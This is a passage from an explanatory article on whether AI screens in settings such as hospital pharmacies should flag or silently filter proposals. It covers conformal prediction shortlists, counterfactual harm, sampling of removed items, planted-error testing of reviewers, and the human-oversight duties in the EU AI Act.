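2. Give the right answer in each case a *score*, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to it. A high score means that the classifier thought the right answer was unlikely.
3. Choose α, the share of future cases in which the shortlist may miss the right answer. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This cut-off, *Q*, is a quantile of the scores.
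4. In a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and keep those that score *Q* or less.

The shortlist then contains the right answer in about 1 − α of new cases. This share is its *coverage*.

Suppose experts have agreed on the right antibiotic for nine of a hospital's past patients, and the scores of those antibiotics are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For 80% coverage, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so *Q* is the eighth score, 0.70. The table shows what happens to four antibiotics for a new patient at 80% and two other coverage levels.

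| Antibiotic | Classifier's probability | Score | 70% coverage (*Q* = 0.55) | 80% coverage (*Q* = 0.70) | 90% coverage (*Q* = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin | 50% | 0.50 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Doxycycline | 32% | 0.68 | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Clarithromycin | 13% | 0.87 | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Co-trimoxazole | 5% | 0.95 | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The method relies on the new patient coming from the same population as the nine old ones. The score of the new patient's right drug is then equally likely to land in any of the ten positions in the ranking, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth old score. This coverage holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor classifier produces longer lists.

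Nine patients are too few for 95% coverage; the hospital would need at least 19. With nine, the position would be 9.5, which rounds up to 10, and there is no tenth score, so the hospital would have to show every drug. Even with 19 patients, coverage with one calibration set could differ a lot from the target. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore prefer a guarantee that limits this difference if the calibration set is large enough.

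The length of the list depends on the case. If the classifier gives one drug a probability of 95%, only that drug stays on the list. If it gives each of the four drugs 25%, they all score 0.75, which is above a *Q* of 0.70, so the list is empty. A designer can let people choose freely when the list is empty, as Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did.

Coverage is also an average, so a shortlist with 90% coverage overall could contain the right drug for 95% of patients with common infections but only 50% of those with a rare one. A pharmacist on a ward full of rare infections would be relying on a guarantee that didn't apply to her patients.

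### People who could go outside the shortlist did worse

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested these shortlists with 2,751 people recruited online, who made 194,407 predictions. Each person looked at distorted photographs and said which of 16 things each one showed, such as a chair, a bear or a truck. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%.

In the *strict* version, people had to choose from the shortlist. The *lenient* version added an "Other" button, which let them pick any of the 16 answers. It seems that the button could only help, because a person who recognised a truck could say so even if the shortlist had left trucks out. But people in the strict version were more accurate at every competitive value of α. (The researchers plotted accuracy across many settings and gave no single figure for either version. At high values of α the two versions converge,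 because many lists are empty and everyone chooses freely.)

The likely reason is that people left shortlists that contained the right answer more often than they found the right answer outside the list. With 95% coverage, the right answer is missing for 50 of every 1,000 images, so the button can help correct at most 50 answers, while people can go wrong by leaving the list on any of the other 950. In the lenient version, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez consistently found fewer cases where people were right although the list lacked the right answer than cases where they were wrong although the list contained it.

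That count doesn't fully explain the difference, because people in the strict version also made wrong choices from lists that contained the right answer. Only the extra mistakes that came from leaving the list can explain why the lenient version did worse. The difference in accuracy was measured directly, though, so it doesn't depend on the explanation.

Strict shortlists don't always help. Ignoring empty lists, a person's accuracy with a strict shortlist is its coverage multiplied by *g*, her accuracy when the list contains the right answer. The table shows how high *g* must be for her to beat the study's two baselines.

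| Coverage | *g* needed to beat people alone (76.0%) | *g* needed to beat the classifier alone (84.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 76.8% | 85.7% |
| 95% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| 90% | 84.4% | 94.2% |
| 80% | 95.0% | Impossible |

Shortening the list lowers coverage and usually raises *g*. In the experiment, when the list contained the right answer, people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on easy images. The best α balances the two effects, and finding it requires testing with real people.

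The researchers found a quick way to do this. A calibration set of 120 images allows only 120 different cut-offs, and their method starts with the middle one. If someone picks the right answer from the list that cut-off produces, the researchers assume she would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. If she picks wrongly although the right answer was there, they assume she would also have failed with any longer list. Each response therefore settles at least about half of the remaining cut-offs, so about seven responses provide some evidence on all 120. The cut-offs found this way did better than those from an earlier method, which relied on a mathematical model of how people choose.

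The participants were not experts, and they were naming everyday objects. A pharmacist who has just talked to the patient may have information that the classifier lacks, which would make an "Other" button more useful to her. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that their result needs testing with specialists such as doctors in real-world settings.

### A wildfire game

A later experiment applied the same idea to a series of decisions, where one bad choice affects the next. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a total of 16,000 rounds of a forest fire game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to some of the healthy tiles nearby.

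An AI agent trained on the game gave every burning tile a score between 0 and 1. The system let the player choose the tile with the best score or any other tile whose score, after a small random boost, came within a margin *ε* of the best. The player could choose any burning tile when *ε* was 1, but nearly always had to make the AI's choice when *ε* was close to 0.

At the best setting, around 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI agent alone. Players lost points for tiles that caught fire, so the first figure probably means that about 30% fewer tiles did.

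Most of that gain came from the AI. The two percentages imply that the agent alone would have beaten unaided players by about 27 or 28%, so the humans added only two or three of the 30 points. Their contribution may be slightly smaller than that, because the researchers tried dozens of values of *ε* and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate a small margin. But the margin over the AI was statistically significant, and several other settings also beat both the human and the AI alone.

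The experiment had no group that saw the AI's scores but could still choose any tile, so it can't show that narrowing works better than annotation. The tiles that players couldn't choose stayed visible but faded, so players could see the whole fire and which moves the system had ruled out. In a hospital, this would be a menu that shows the penicillin in grey. The pharmacist couldn't select it, but she wouldn't forget it, as people tend to forget hidden options, and she could call someone to contest its removal.

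Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy task, but it shows that restricting people's choices can help even when they can still see the options they aren't allowed to choose.

### Counterfactual harm

A shortlist can raise average accuracy and still ruin decisions that people would have got right. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define this as *counterfactual harm*. Write *y* for the right answer, *h* for the answer a person gives on her own, and *h′* for the answer she would give with the shortlist *C*. The harm in one case is

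max{0, 1[*h* = *y*] − 1[*h′* = *y*]},

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The harm is therefore 1 if she would be right alone and wrong with the shortlist, and 0 otherwise.

Nobody can observe both answers, because the same person can't face the same case for the first time twice. The researchers get around this with an assumption called *counterfactual monotonicity*. It holds that anyone who would pick the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from any shorter list that still contained it. The shortlist then does harm only by leaving out the right answer, and the formula becomes

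1[*h* = *y* and *y* is not in *C*].

The average harm is the share of cases in which people are right on their own but the shortlist omits the right answer. Before anyone used the shortlist, a hospital could calculate this from records of unaided decisions for which it knows the right answers.

Suppose pharmacists working alone choose the right antibiotic for 760 of 1,000 patients, and a shortlist with 95% coverage omits the right drug for 50. If the pharmacists would have chosen correctly for 20 of those 50 without the shortlist, the harm is 2% (20 of 1,000 decisions). If their overall accuracy with the shortlist rises to 86%, they get 100 more decisions right, so the shortlist must have corrected 120 wrong decisions and caused 20 new errors.

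The harm from the shortlist can't exceed the share of cases in which it omits the right answer, which is 5% here. It is usually lower because the pharmacists would have got some of those cases wrong anyway. The harm is small if the pharmacists and the classifier find the same patients difficult, and approaches 5% if the pharmacists are good at exactly the cases where the classifier fails. The main reason to involve a person is that their strengths differ from the classifier's, but that difference also makes it more harmful to restrict their choice.

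The monotonicity assumption is plausible, but nobody can test it. It could fail if seeing a third drug reminded the pharmacist of a reason to reject the second. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker assumption, that a shorter list containing the right answer never lowers people's *chance* of choosing it. Experiments can test this, and the image study supports it except on easy images. However, the weaker assumption gives only a range for the harm:

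- the lower limit is the share of cases in which people are right alone and the list omits the right answer
- the upper limit adds the cases in which people are wrong alone and the list contains it

In the antibiotic example, the pharmacists working alone were wrong about 240 patients, and the shortlist contained the right drug for 210 of them. The harm could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 23%. A range that wide isn't much use to a hospital, and Straitouri and colleagues often found wide ranges in practice.

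Under the stronger assumption, designers can set a limit on harm and find the shortest lists that respect it. Suppose the hospital has *n* past cases, and a shortlist would have done harm in *j* of them. The expected harm in a new case stays within the limit if

(*j* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit.

With 499 cases and a limit of 1%, the hospital could accept up to four harmful cases. With fewer than 99, it couldn't promise to meet that limit even if it found no harm.

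Straitouri and colleagues measured the trade-off between harm and accuracy on the same kind of distorted images, using five classifiers. Every setting that removed options caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm. They may not have exceeded it by much, since the researchers also note that accuracy was highest where harm was close to 1%. There was hardly any trade-off on less distorted images, which people working alone got right 86 to 90% of the time.

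For most of these results, the researchers estimated people's accuracy with a statistical model of how they choose from a list. Real choices from the 2,751-person study gave somewhat different accuracies but the same pattern. The harm measure counts all wrong answers equally. That would be a serious flaw in a hospital, where one wrong antibiotic might work slightly less well than the right one and another might cause a fatal reaction.

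### Retinal photographs that nobody reviews

Prediction sets are better suited to choosing among several options than to reviewing a queue. A pharmacist reviewing a queue can only approve or reject each item, so removing one of those options makes the decision for her. The closest equivalent for a queue is an automated screening step that decides some cases and sends her the rest.

In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) examined such a screen for photographs of the back of the eye. Specialists reviewed only the images that the AI marked as positive for a disease. If the AI judged an image free of the disease, that result was final. This screen removes the cases that look safe, as automatic approval would in the hospital pharmacy.

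Three retina specialists had already read all 6,904 images without the AI. The researchers used these readings to work out what would have happened if the specialists had seen only the images the AI marked positive. They judged each specialist against the other two, leaving out images on which those two disagreed. The table gives the sensitivity of the whole process, not of the AI alone.

| Disease | Images still reviewed | Sensitivity, specialists alone | Sensitivity with the AI screen | Diseased images all three specialists identified | Number of these the AI ruled out |
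|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 7.3–8.0% | 91.7% | 88.4% | 417 | 15 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 11.7–11.9% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 305 | 0 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 13.5–16.8% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 552 | 8 |

(The last two columns follow from the sensitivities and numbers of images that Park and colleagues published for each specialist.)

For vein occlusion, specialists could have skipped 88% of the images without missing any more disease. For diabetic retinopathy, they would have skipped about 92% and missed 15 cases that all three had spotted. Those 15 are plain examples of counterfactual harm, because each specialist was right without the screen, which would have removed the image. They are 0.2% of all the images but 3.6% of the clear cases of diabetic retinopathy, so how large the harm looks to a hospital will depend on which total it uses.

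The 15 losses also show that a calibrated threshold can miss its target on new data. The researchers had set the AI's thresholds on other data to catch 99% of diseased images, but it caught only 96.4% of the 417 clear cases of diabetic retinopathy. With a true miss rate of 1%, it would have missed about four of them instead of 15.

A stricter threshold, set to catch 99.5%, reduced the loss of sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy from about three percentage points to one. Specialists still reviewed only 8 to 9% of images. The same change did little to reduce the loss for macular degeneration, even though specialists reviewed 18 to 22% of images. The right threshold therefore differs between diseases, even in the same photograph.

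Removing images also prevented some human mistakes. One specialist had wrongly diagnosed macular degeneration in about 473 healthy images. The screen would have cut this to about 234 and raised that specialist's accuracy from 92.6% to 96.1%, but it would also have caused eight missed cases. The other two specialists made far fewer false diagnoses, so they had less to gain. The average improvement on healthy images across the three specialists was not statistically significant.

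These results assume that specialists would read each image exactly as they had before, which is unlikely. About 6% of the original images showed diabetic retinopathy, compared with roughly 80% of those the AI would have sent to specialists. People tend to report disease more readily when they find it more often, and the specialists would also know that the AI had called each image positive. Both would probably lead them to miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms among the images they reviewed, but they would still miss any cases the AI had filtered out.

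The researchers excluded poor-quality images and those that the specialists disagreed about. Excluding the disagreements removed 6 to 12% of the images from the analysis of macular degeneration, where doubtful cases are common. Park and colleagues accept that these exclusions may make the screen look safer and more efficient than it would be in practice. VUNO, the company that makes the software, employs at least one of the authors.

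The AI checked for only three diseases. A specialist who looks at a photograph for signs of diabetes may also notice glaucoma, but not if the AI has already cleared the image. Park and colleagues found a similar problem among the 12 diseased images that their combined screen for all three diseases missed. Of the seven that specialists had labelled as macular degeneration, three showed damage typical of severe short-sightedness, which the AI had no category for. The AI was arguably right that these three images showed none of its target diseases, but the patients still had an eye problem.

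### Withholding the AI's opinion

A system can also show the reviewer every case and withhold only the AI's judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that this would often be the better choice for radiologists. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's estimate of the chance of each disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

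The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their diagnoses on average, even though their own estimates moved towards the AI's. Diagnoses got better when the AI was very confident and worse when it was unsure. They also got better when the radiologist was uncertain and worse when the radiologist was confident. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses.

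More information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's estimates with their own, and found two. On average, radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its estimates as independent of their own, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

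An example shows why the second mistake does damage. Suppose a disease is initially as likely to be present as absent, and a faint shadow makes it three times as likely to be present as absent. The radiologist and the AI both detect the shadow, and each puts the chance of disease at 75%. If their opinions rested on separate evidence, the odds would multiply to 9 to 1, or 90%. But both rest on the same shadow, so the chance is still 75%, and a radiologist who counts it twice becomes far too confident.

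According to the researchers' model, radiologists can do worse with the AI if they double count evidence that it also used, whereas giving it too little weight would only waste some of its value. They calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees its estimate. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would benefit from using both. Training might therefore be an alternative to withholding the AI's estimate, although the experiment didn't test it. The AI also dated from 2019, and a better one could change how cases should be divided.

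The equivalent for a pharmacist would be a system that shows every proposal but displays the screen's risk score only when the score is very high or very low. McLaughlin and Spiess's theoretical model also supports withholding a recommendation when the algorithm is unsure. The hospital would have to explain what a missing score means, because a missing score could reassure the pharmacist, as a missing flag does.

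### What carries over to a risk screen

A prediction set removes answers that are unlikely to be right, while a risk screen removes proposals that look dangerous, so one can keep a drug that the other removes. In the worked example, the classifier gave amoxicillin a 50% chance of being the best choice, so the shortlist kept it at all three levels of coverage. A risk screen that matched amoxicillin to an old allergy entry would remove it regardless of that probability.

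The designers of a shortlist also choose how often it may omit the right answer, and can check the actual rate on known cases. A hospital often doesn't know how often its risk screen removes the right answer, and the benefit of a strict shortlist can disappear quickly as these omissions become more common.

A hospital could use conformal prediction to find a safer threshold. The method works with any score, as Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez point out, so the hospital could use the screen's own risk score. It would take, say, 199 past patients whose right drug it knows and sort the screen's risk scores for those drugs from lowest to highest. For 95% coverage, it would set the threshold just above the 190th score. The screen would then remove the right drug for about 5% of similar patients.

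This wouldn't limit how many dangerous drugs the screen let through, so the hospital would have to measure that separately. The hospital would also need to know the right drug for patients who never received it, because a calibration set of only pharmacist-approved drugs would leave out many of the cases where the screen might be wrong. The coverage would hold only while new patients resembled those in the calibration set and the generator and screen stayed the same.

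The method also needs a score that can take many values. An allergy rule either matches or doesn't, so it has no threshold to adjust. The hospital can only count how often the rule removes the right drug and decide whether the rule should block proposals or just flag them.

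## How to check what a filter removes

Someone has to read the proposals a rule removes to count how often it removes the right drug for the patient. A hospital can arrange this without showing every proposal to every pharmacist. It can give the reviewing pharmacist some information about the removals, let her or a colleague open them, or have an auditor read a random sample. These checks don't measure how many errors she misses in the proposals she does see, so the hospital also has to test her.

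### Between showing everything and hiding everything

Four arrangements lie between annotation and filtering. The table shows how far each one restores what a filter hides, including errors that the screen missed and that only look cleared. It uses the example where the screen removes 80 harmful proposals and 90 sound ones, and assumes that judging a removed proposal takes two minutes.

| Arrangement | Errors the screen caught | Sound proposals it removed | Errors it missed | Extra time |
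|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with the number removed | Rough number only | Still hidden | Still hidden | Seconds |
| Summary by reason | Pattern visible | Hints about where to look | Easier to find if the summary lists what the screen doesn't check | A few minutes |
| Quarantine that the reviewer can open | Visible if she opens them | Recoverable if she opens them | Little change | Two minutes for each proposal opened |
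| Second reviewer for removed proposals | Visible to the second reviewer | Recoverable | Still hidden | 5 hours 40 minutes |

A notice reading "170 proposals withheld" is mostly useful for spotting changes. If the number jumps to 300 in the week after a laboratory replaces its equipment, somebody should find out why. The generator may be making more mistakes, or the screen may be rejecting more sound proposals, and nobody can tell which from the number alone.

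A summary of removals by reason can help reveal a filter's mistakes. If it shows that 60 proposals exceeded a dose limit and that 55 of those were for patients tested at one laboratory, the fault fairly clearly involves that laboratory's results. If it shows 30 removals because of penicillin allergies recorded in childhood, the pharmacist has a good idea of where to look for sound proposals that were wrongly removed. But the summary can only group removals by what the filter recorded, so a fault spread across several of those groups may not show up.

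A quarantine lets the pharmacist open the removed proposals and approve them. Suppose she opens a tenth of them at random, approves 10% of the harmful ones she sees and rejects 40% of the sound ones because of the warning. She recovers about five sound proposals and approves about one harmful one. With annotation, she would see all of the proposals and, at the same rates, recover 54 sound ones and approve 8 harmful ones. Opening a tenth at random therefore gives her a tenth of the benefit, work and harm of annotation. A quarantine improves on this trade-off only if she can tell which proposals are worth opening, so it should include a summary of the removed proposals grouped by reason for removal.

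If a second reviewer reads only the removed proposals, 47% of those she reads are harmful. Under the signal detection formula, with the costs used earlier and a *d′* of 2, she would restore about 44 of the 90 sound proposals and let through about 2 of the 80 harmful ones. The first pharmacist would still miss 8 of the 20 harmful proposals on the filtered list, so about 10 would get through in total. The formula gives the same total for a single pharmacist who reads everything with flags and uses separate thresholds for flagged and unflagged proposals. The amount of reading is also the same.

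Splitting the list is therefore worthwhile only if the second reviewer has an advantage, such as specialist knowledge of kidney dosing or more time per case. It could also do harm if the first pharmacist relaxes because she knows a colleague is handling the dangerous proposals.

### Sampling the removed proposals

If a filter removes 10,000 proposals, reading them all at two minutes each takes 333 hours. Lawyers have a similar problem. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and a search may leave hundreds of thousands of emails that nobody will read. They check this discard pile with an *elusion test*, which works as follows:

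1. Collect the documents that the search did not retrieve, along with any that reviewers judged irrelevant.
2. Read a random sample of them.
3. Divide the number of relevant documents in the sample by the size of the sample. This is the *elusion rate*.
4. Multiply the rate by the size of the pile to estimate how many relevant documents the search missed.

The elusion test has become popular with lawyers who use software to sort documents, according to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, because its result is easier to interpret and because estimating the accuracy of the whole search takes a burdensome amount of reading when relevant documents are very rare. In a case described in Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, a court found the test reasonable and proportional for checking what agreed keywords had missed.

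In the hospital, the auditor checks the removed proposals for sound ones. Suppose she spends ten hours reading 300 of the 10,000 and finds that the screen was right to remove them all. Some of the others may still be sound. If a share *w* of all removals were wrong, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − *w*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *w* is about 1%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the screen wrongly removed no more than about 100 of the 10,000. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit on *w*.

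If the auditor expects to find some wrong removals, she needs enough proposals to estimate the rate. For a margin of error *e* at 95% confidence, the sample size is

*n* = 1.96² · *w*(1 − *w*) / *e*².

For a rate near 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or about 456. The formula doesn't include the total number of removals, so a hospital with 100,000 removals would need to read about the same number. Rates near 50% require more reading for the same margin. In the example with 1,000 proposals, 53% of removals are wrong, and estimating a rate like that to within 5 points requires reading about 383 removed proposals.

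### Why a low elusion rate can mislead

A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows the limits of the test. Philip Favro, whom the court appointed to settle the companies' disagreements over evidence, describes it in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023). Deal Genius read a random sample of 2,397 documents from its discard pile and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro applied that rate to the full pile, which had by then grown to 662,502 documents, and estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained.

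With only two relevant documents in the sample, that estimate is very rough. The 95% interval runs from about 70 to about 2,000.

O2COOL then asked for one more search, using two people's names and a description of the product. It found 28 documents, all relevant. The elusion test's sample had contained none of them, which Favro thought cast doubt on the test. But a sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time, even if Deal Genius had drawn it perfectly. A random sample can estimate how many relevant documents are left but is a poor way to find a small group of important ones. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search, which had found 18 new documents.

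A hospital should therefore also search its removed proposals for specific problems. Suppose one rule accounted for only 50 of the 10,000 removals and was wrong every time. A random sample of 300 would miss all 50 about 22% of the time. Reading ten removals from every rule would expose the fault. The auditor could also check which drugs pharmacists often had to order by hand, since the screen might have removed proposals for them.

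Favro also cites a warning that a low elusion rate measures only what a search missed, not how that compares with what it found. Missing 530 documents is a much larger failure if the search found 500 than if it found 50,000. In *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, ACEDS argues that sampling the discard pile alone can make a search look more complete than it is, and recommends also sampling both the documents reviewers judged relevant and those they judged irrelevant.

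The hospital has the same three piles: proposals the screen removed, proposals the pharmacist approved and proposals she rejected. Only the approved pile contains the errors that both the screen and the pharmacist missed. If she catches half of the 20 errors that the screen missed, about 10 remain among her approvals, or a little over 1%. A sample of 300 approvals would contain three or four of them, enough to show that such errors exist but not to measure a small change in their rate.

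All these counts depend on the auditor's judgement. If she mistakes one in twenty harmful proposals for a sound one, she will report that about 5% of removals were wrong even if every removal was right. A second pharmacist should therefore check every proposal that the auditor calls a wrong removal, which doesn't take long when there are few. The auditor may also tend to agree with the screen if she knows that it removed everything she is reading. Mixing in some proposals that passed, without marking which are which, would prevent that.

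### Planting known errors

Sampling the approved proposals measures the screen and the pharmacist together. To measure the pharmacist separately, the hospital can plant errors among the proposals she sees and count how many she catches. Researchers tested radiologists similarly by adding known cancers to the routine mammograms at an urban hospital.

Suppose a pharmacist catches 14 of 20 planted errors. Her catch rate is 70%, but with so few errors the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so she might be missing half of the errors or only one in seven. Narrowing the margin to 10 points on either side would take about 81 planted errors per pharmacist, so a hospital will usually learn more by pooling all its pharmacists' results than by ranking them.

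Comparing two designs takes far more planted errors. A hospital would need about 600 under each design to have an 80% chance of telling a miss rate of 50% from one of 58%, the rate at which filtering became the more dangerous design in an earlier example. Few hospitals could plant that many alone, so several would probably have to pool their results.

The planted errors also have to resemble the errors that get past the screen. A pharmacist who catches every tenfold overdose may still miss a weekly drug ordered daily, and only the second kind of error would reach her under filtering. The hospital can take errors from past incidents, run each one through the screen, and plant only those that get past it.

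Planting too many errors would distort the measurement, because people catch more errors when errors are common. Adding 20 to the 830 proposals on a filtered list would nearly double the share of harmful proposals, from 2.4% to 4.7%. Adding 20 to a list of 8,300 would raise it only to about 2.6%. Ten pharmacists who each review 40 proposals a day would take about a month to review 8,300.

### Keeping planted errors away from patients

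The most serious danger is that somebody acts on a planted error. At a catch rate of 70%, pharmacists approve 6 of every 20 planted errors, and each approval could become an order for a real patient. The hospital needs a separate block that recognises planted proposals and stops them after approval. If it plants 20 a month, pharmacists will approve about 72 a year. A block that fails once in a hundred times will then let a harmful order through roughly every 17 months, a risk that would be hard to justify for a measurement.

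Fictitious patients are safer than real ones because no nurse can give them a drug. However, a pharmacist may notice that a patient isn't on any ward, and the dispensary might still prepare the drug. The safest method is a simulation with copies of old charts. Anthropic's coding study took a similar approach, so approving a planted command ran nothing dangerous. But pharmacists may behave differently when they know that no patient depends on them.

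Whichever method the hospital uses, the software should reveal each planted error as soon as the pharmacist has decided on it. Otherwise she may telephone the ward about a problem that doesn't exist. Staff should also know in advance that the hospital plants errors. The drawback is that a pharmacist who finds a real error may assume it is a test and reject it without reporting it.

### Why unflagged cases still need review

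A hospital that spends all its checking time on what its screen marks could miss problems in the rest, as a simulation of American food assistance shows. From October 2027, a federal law passed in 2025 will make states pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. The rate counts overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Alex Chohlas-Wood used federal audit records to compare three ways of checking cases before payment. Twenty-seven of the jurisdictions he examined started at or above the 6% limit.

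| Method | What reviewers check | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags only | Specific problems that the AI flags | 19 of 27 |
| Risk scores only | Chosen parts of each case, riskiest cases first | 25 of 27 |
| Combined | All the flags, then ordinary review of cases without flags | 26 of 27 |

The AI can flag a wage that a caseworker copied wrongly from a payslip, because the two documents disagree, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the file contains no sign of it. Ordinary review of unflagged cases can still find some of those errors. When Chohlas-Wood assumed the AI could detect fewer types of error, flags alone worked in only 14 jurisdictions, while the combined method still worked in 25.

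Risk scores alone also took about seven times as much review time as the combined method in the median jurisdiction where both worked. Much of that difference comes from the assumptions that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. If ordinary checks also succeed 80% of the time, the ratio falls to 2.8.

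In the combined method, reviewers who had dealt with the flags in a case did not search the rest of it, a weakness that matters for annotation in general. A version that let them also check the unflagged parts brought all 27 jurisdictions below the limit, although it usually cost more. A pharmacist could make the same mistake if she resolved a flag about the dose and approved the order without checking how often the patient would take the drug.

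Chohlas-Wood created the flags for this study from errors in the audit records, without having an AI read any files. He left out a random fifth of the detectable errors and added false flags. He also assumed that an ordinary check was equally likely to succeed however rare errors were. Reviewers who find fewer errors in unflagged cases may search them less carefully, so the simulation could overstate how much ordinary review adds.

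### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, the choice between flags and filters may also be a legal question. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, and the European Commission's text of *Article 14* covers human oversight. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

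- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

The duty about automation bias is hard to enforce because an inspector can't easily check whether a pharmacist is aware of the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. Awareness may not help much either, since teaching participants about automation bias in Skitka's experiment did not reduce omission errors.

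None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by existing EU safety law, listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 |

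Other systems already on the market come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A dosing adviser that counts as a medical device would probably fall under Annex I.

### Whether anyone can override a removal they can't see

Article 14 doesn't mention filtering, so lawyers could argue either way about a silent filter.

The argument against it starts from the power to override the output "in any particular situation". A pharmacist can't reverse the removal of a proposal she never knew existed. She also can't monitor the generator for anomalies if the screen removes them first. The argument is stronger for recruitment. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications". For those systems,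 the filtering is part of what people are supposed to oversee.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the AI selects four men and three women for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, which could be a sign of unfairness. But a recruiter who sees only the seven selected candidates can't calculate either rate, because she doesn't know how many men and women the system rejected.

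The argument for allowing silent filters is that the generator and the screen may form one system, whose output is the list the pharmacist sees. On this view, a removed proposal is an intermediate result, like the many possible answers a model computes and discards. The pharmacist can still disregard the list and order whatever she thinks is right. Under Article 14, providers may also build oversight measures into the system, and those measures need only be proportionate. The person who can override a removal doesn't have to be the pharmacist, so a second reviewer with access to quarantined proposals might be enough.

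This second argument seems reasonable for a queue of drug suggestions, where removing a proposal leaves the patient's existing order in place and the pharmacist can still change it. It is much weaker for recruitment, where removing an application usually means rejecting the applicant, and the AI has made that decision alone if nobody sees the removal. Courts haven't had to choose between these readings because the duties don't apply yet.

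The logging rules help somewhat. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't say that the log must include removed outputs, but it would be hard to identify a filter's risks without recording what it removed, so a provider that left removals out would need to justify the omission.

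The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets the same six-month minimum for providers. That is long enough for a monthly sample of removals. But somebody can use a log to override a removal only if she reads it while the decision can still change. A rejected applicant gains little if an auditor finds the mistake after the company has filled the job.

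Punzi and colleagues turn the Act's requirements into 488 questions for developers of recruitment software. One question is which outputs or patterns the developers treat as signs of risk, such as the systematic rejection of candidates from certain linguistic backgrounds. Finding such a pattern requires a record of the rejected candidates, even if no recruiter reads it.

### Choosing between flags and filters

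Filtering is easiest to justify when a proposal can do harm just by being seen. If the generator includes another patient's HIV result in its explanation, a flag would come too late, because the pharmacist would already have read the result. The hospital can instead remove the proposal and let a privacy officer examine it. Most drug proposals don't carry this risk, although seeing a wrong dose can still influence the pharmacist's own estimate.

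The choice between filtering and flagging also depends on which mistakes the hospital can undo. A fatal injection can't be reversed, which favours a filter or a block after approval. But withholding a sound proposal can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if a patient with sepsis needs an antibiotic within the hour. In that case the pharmacist should see the proposal with a flag. When both mistakes are easy to correct, flags have the extra advantage that the hospital learns from the pharmacist's decisions.

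A pharmacist who gets about seven flags a day can read each one properly, but one who gets hundreds will probably start to dismiss them. At that volume, it may be safer to filter the recommendations and regularly check a random sample of those removed.

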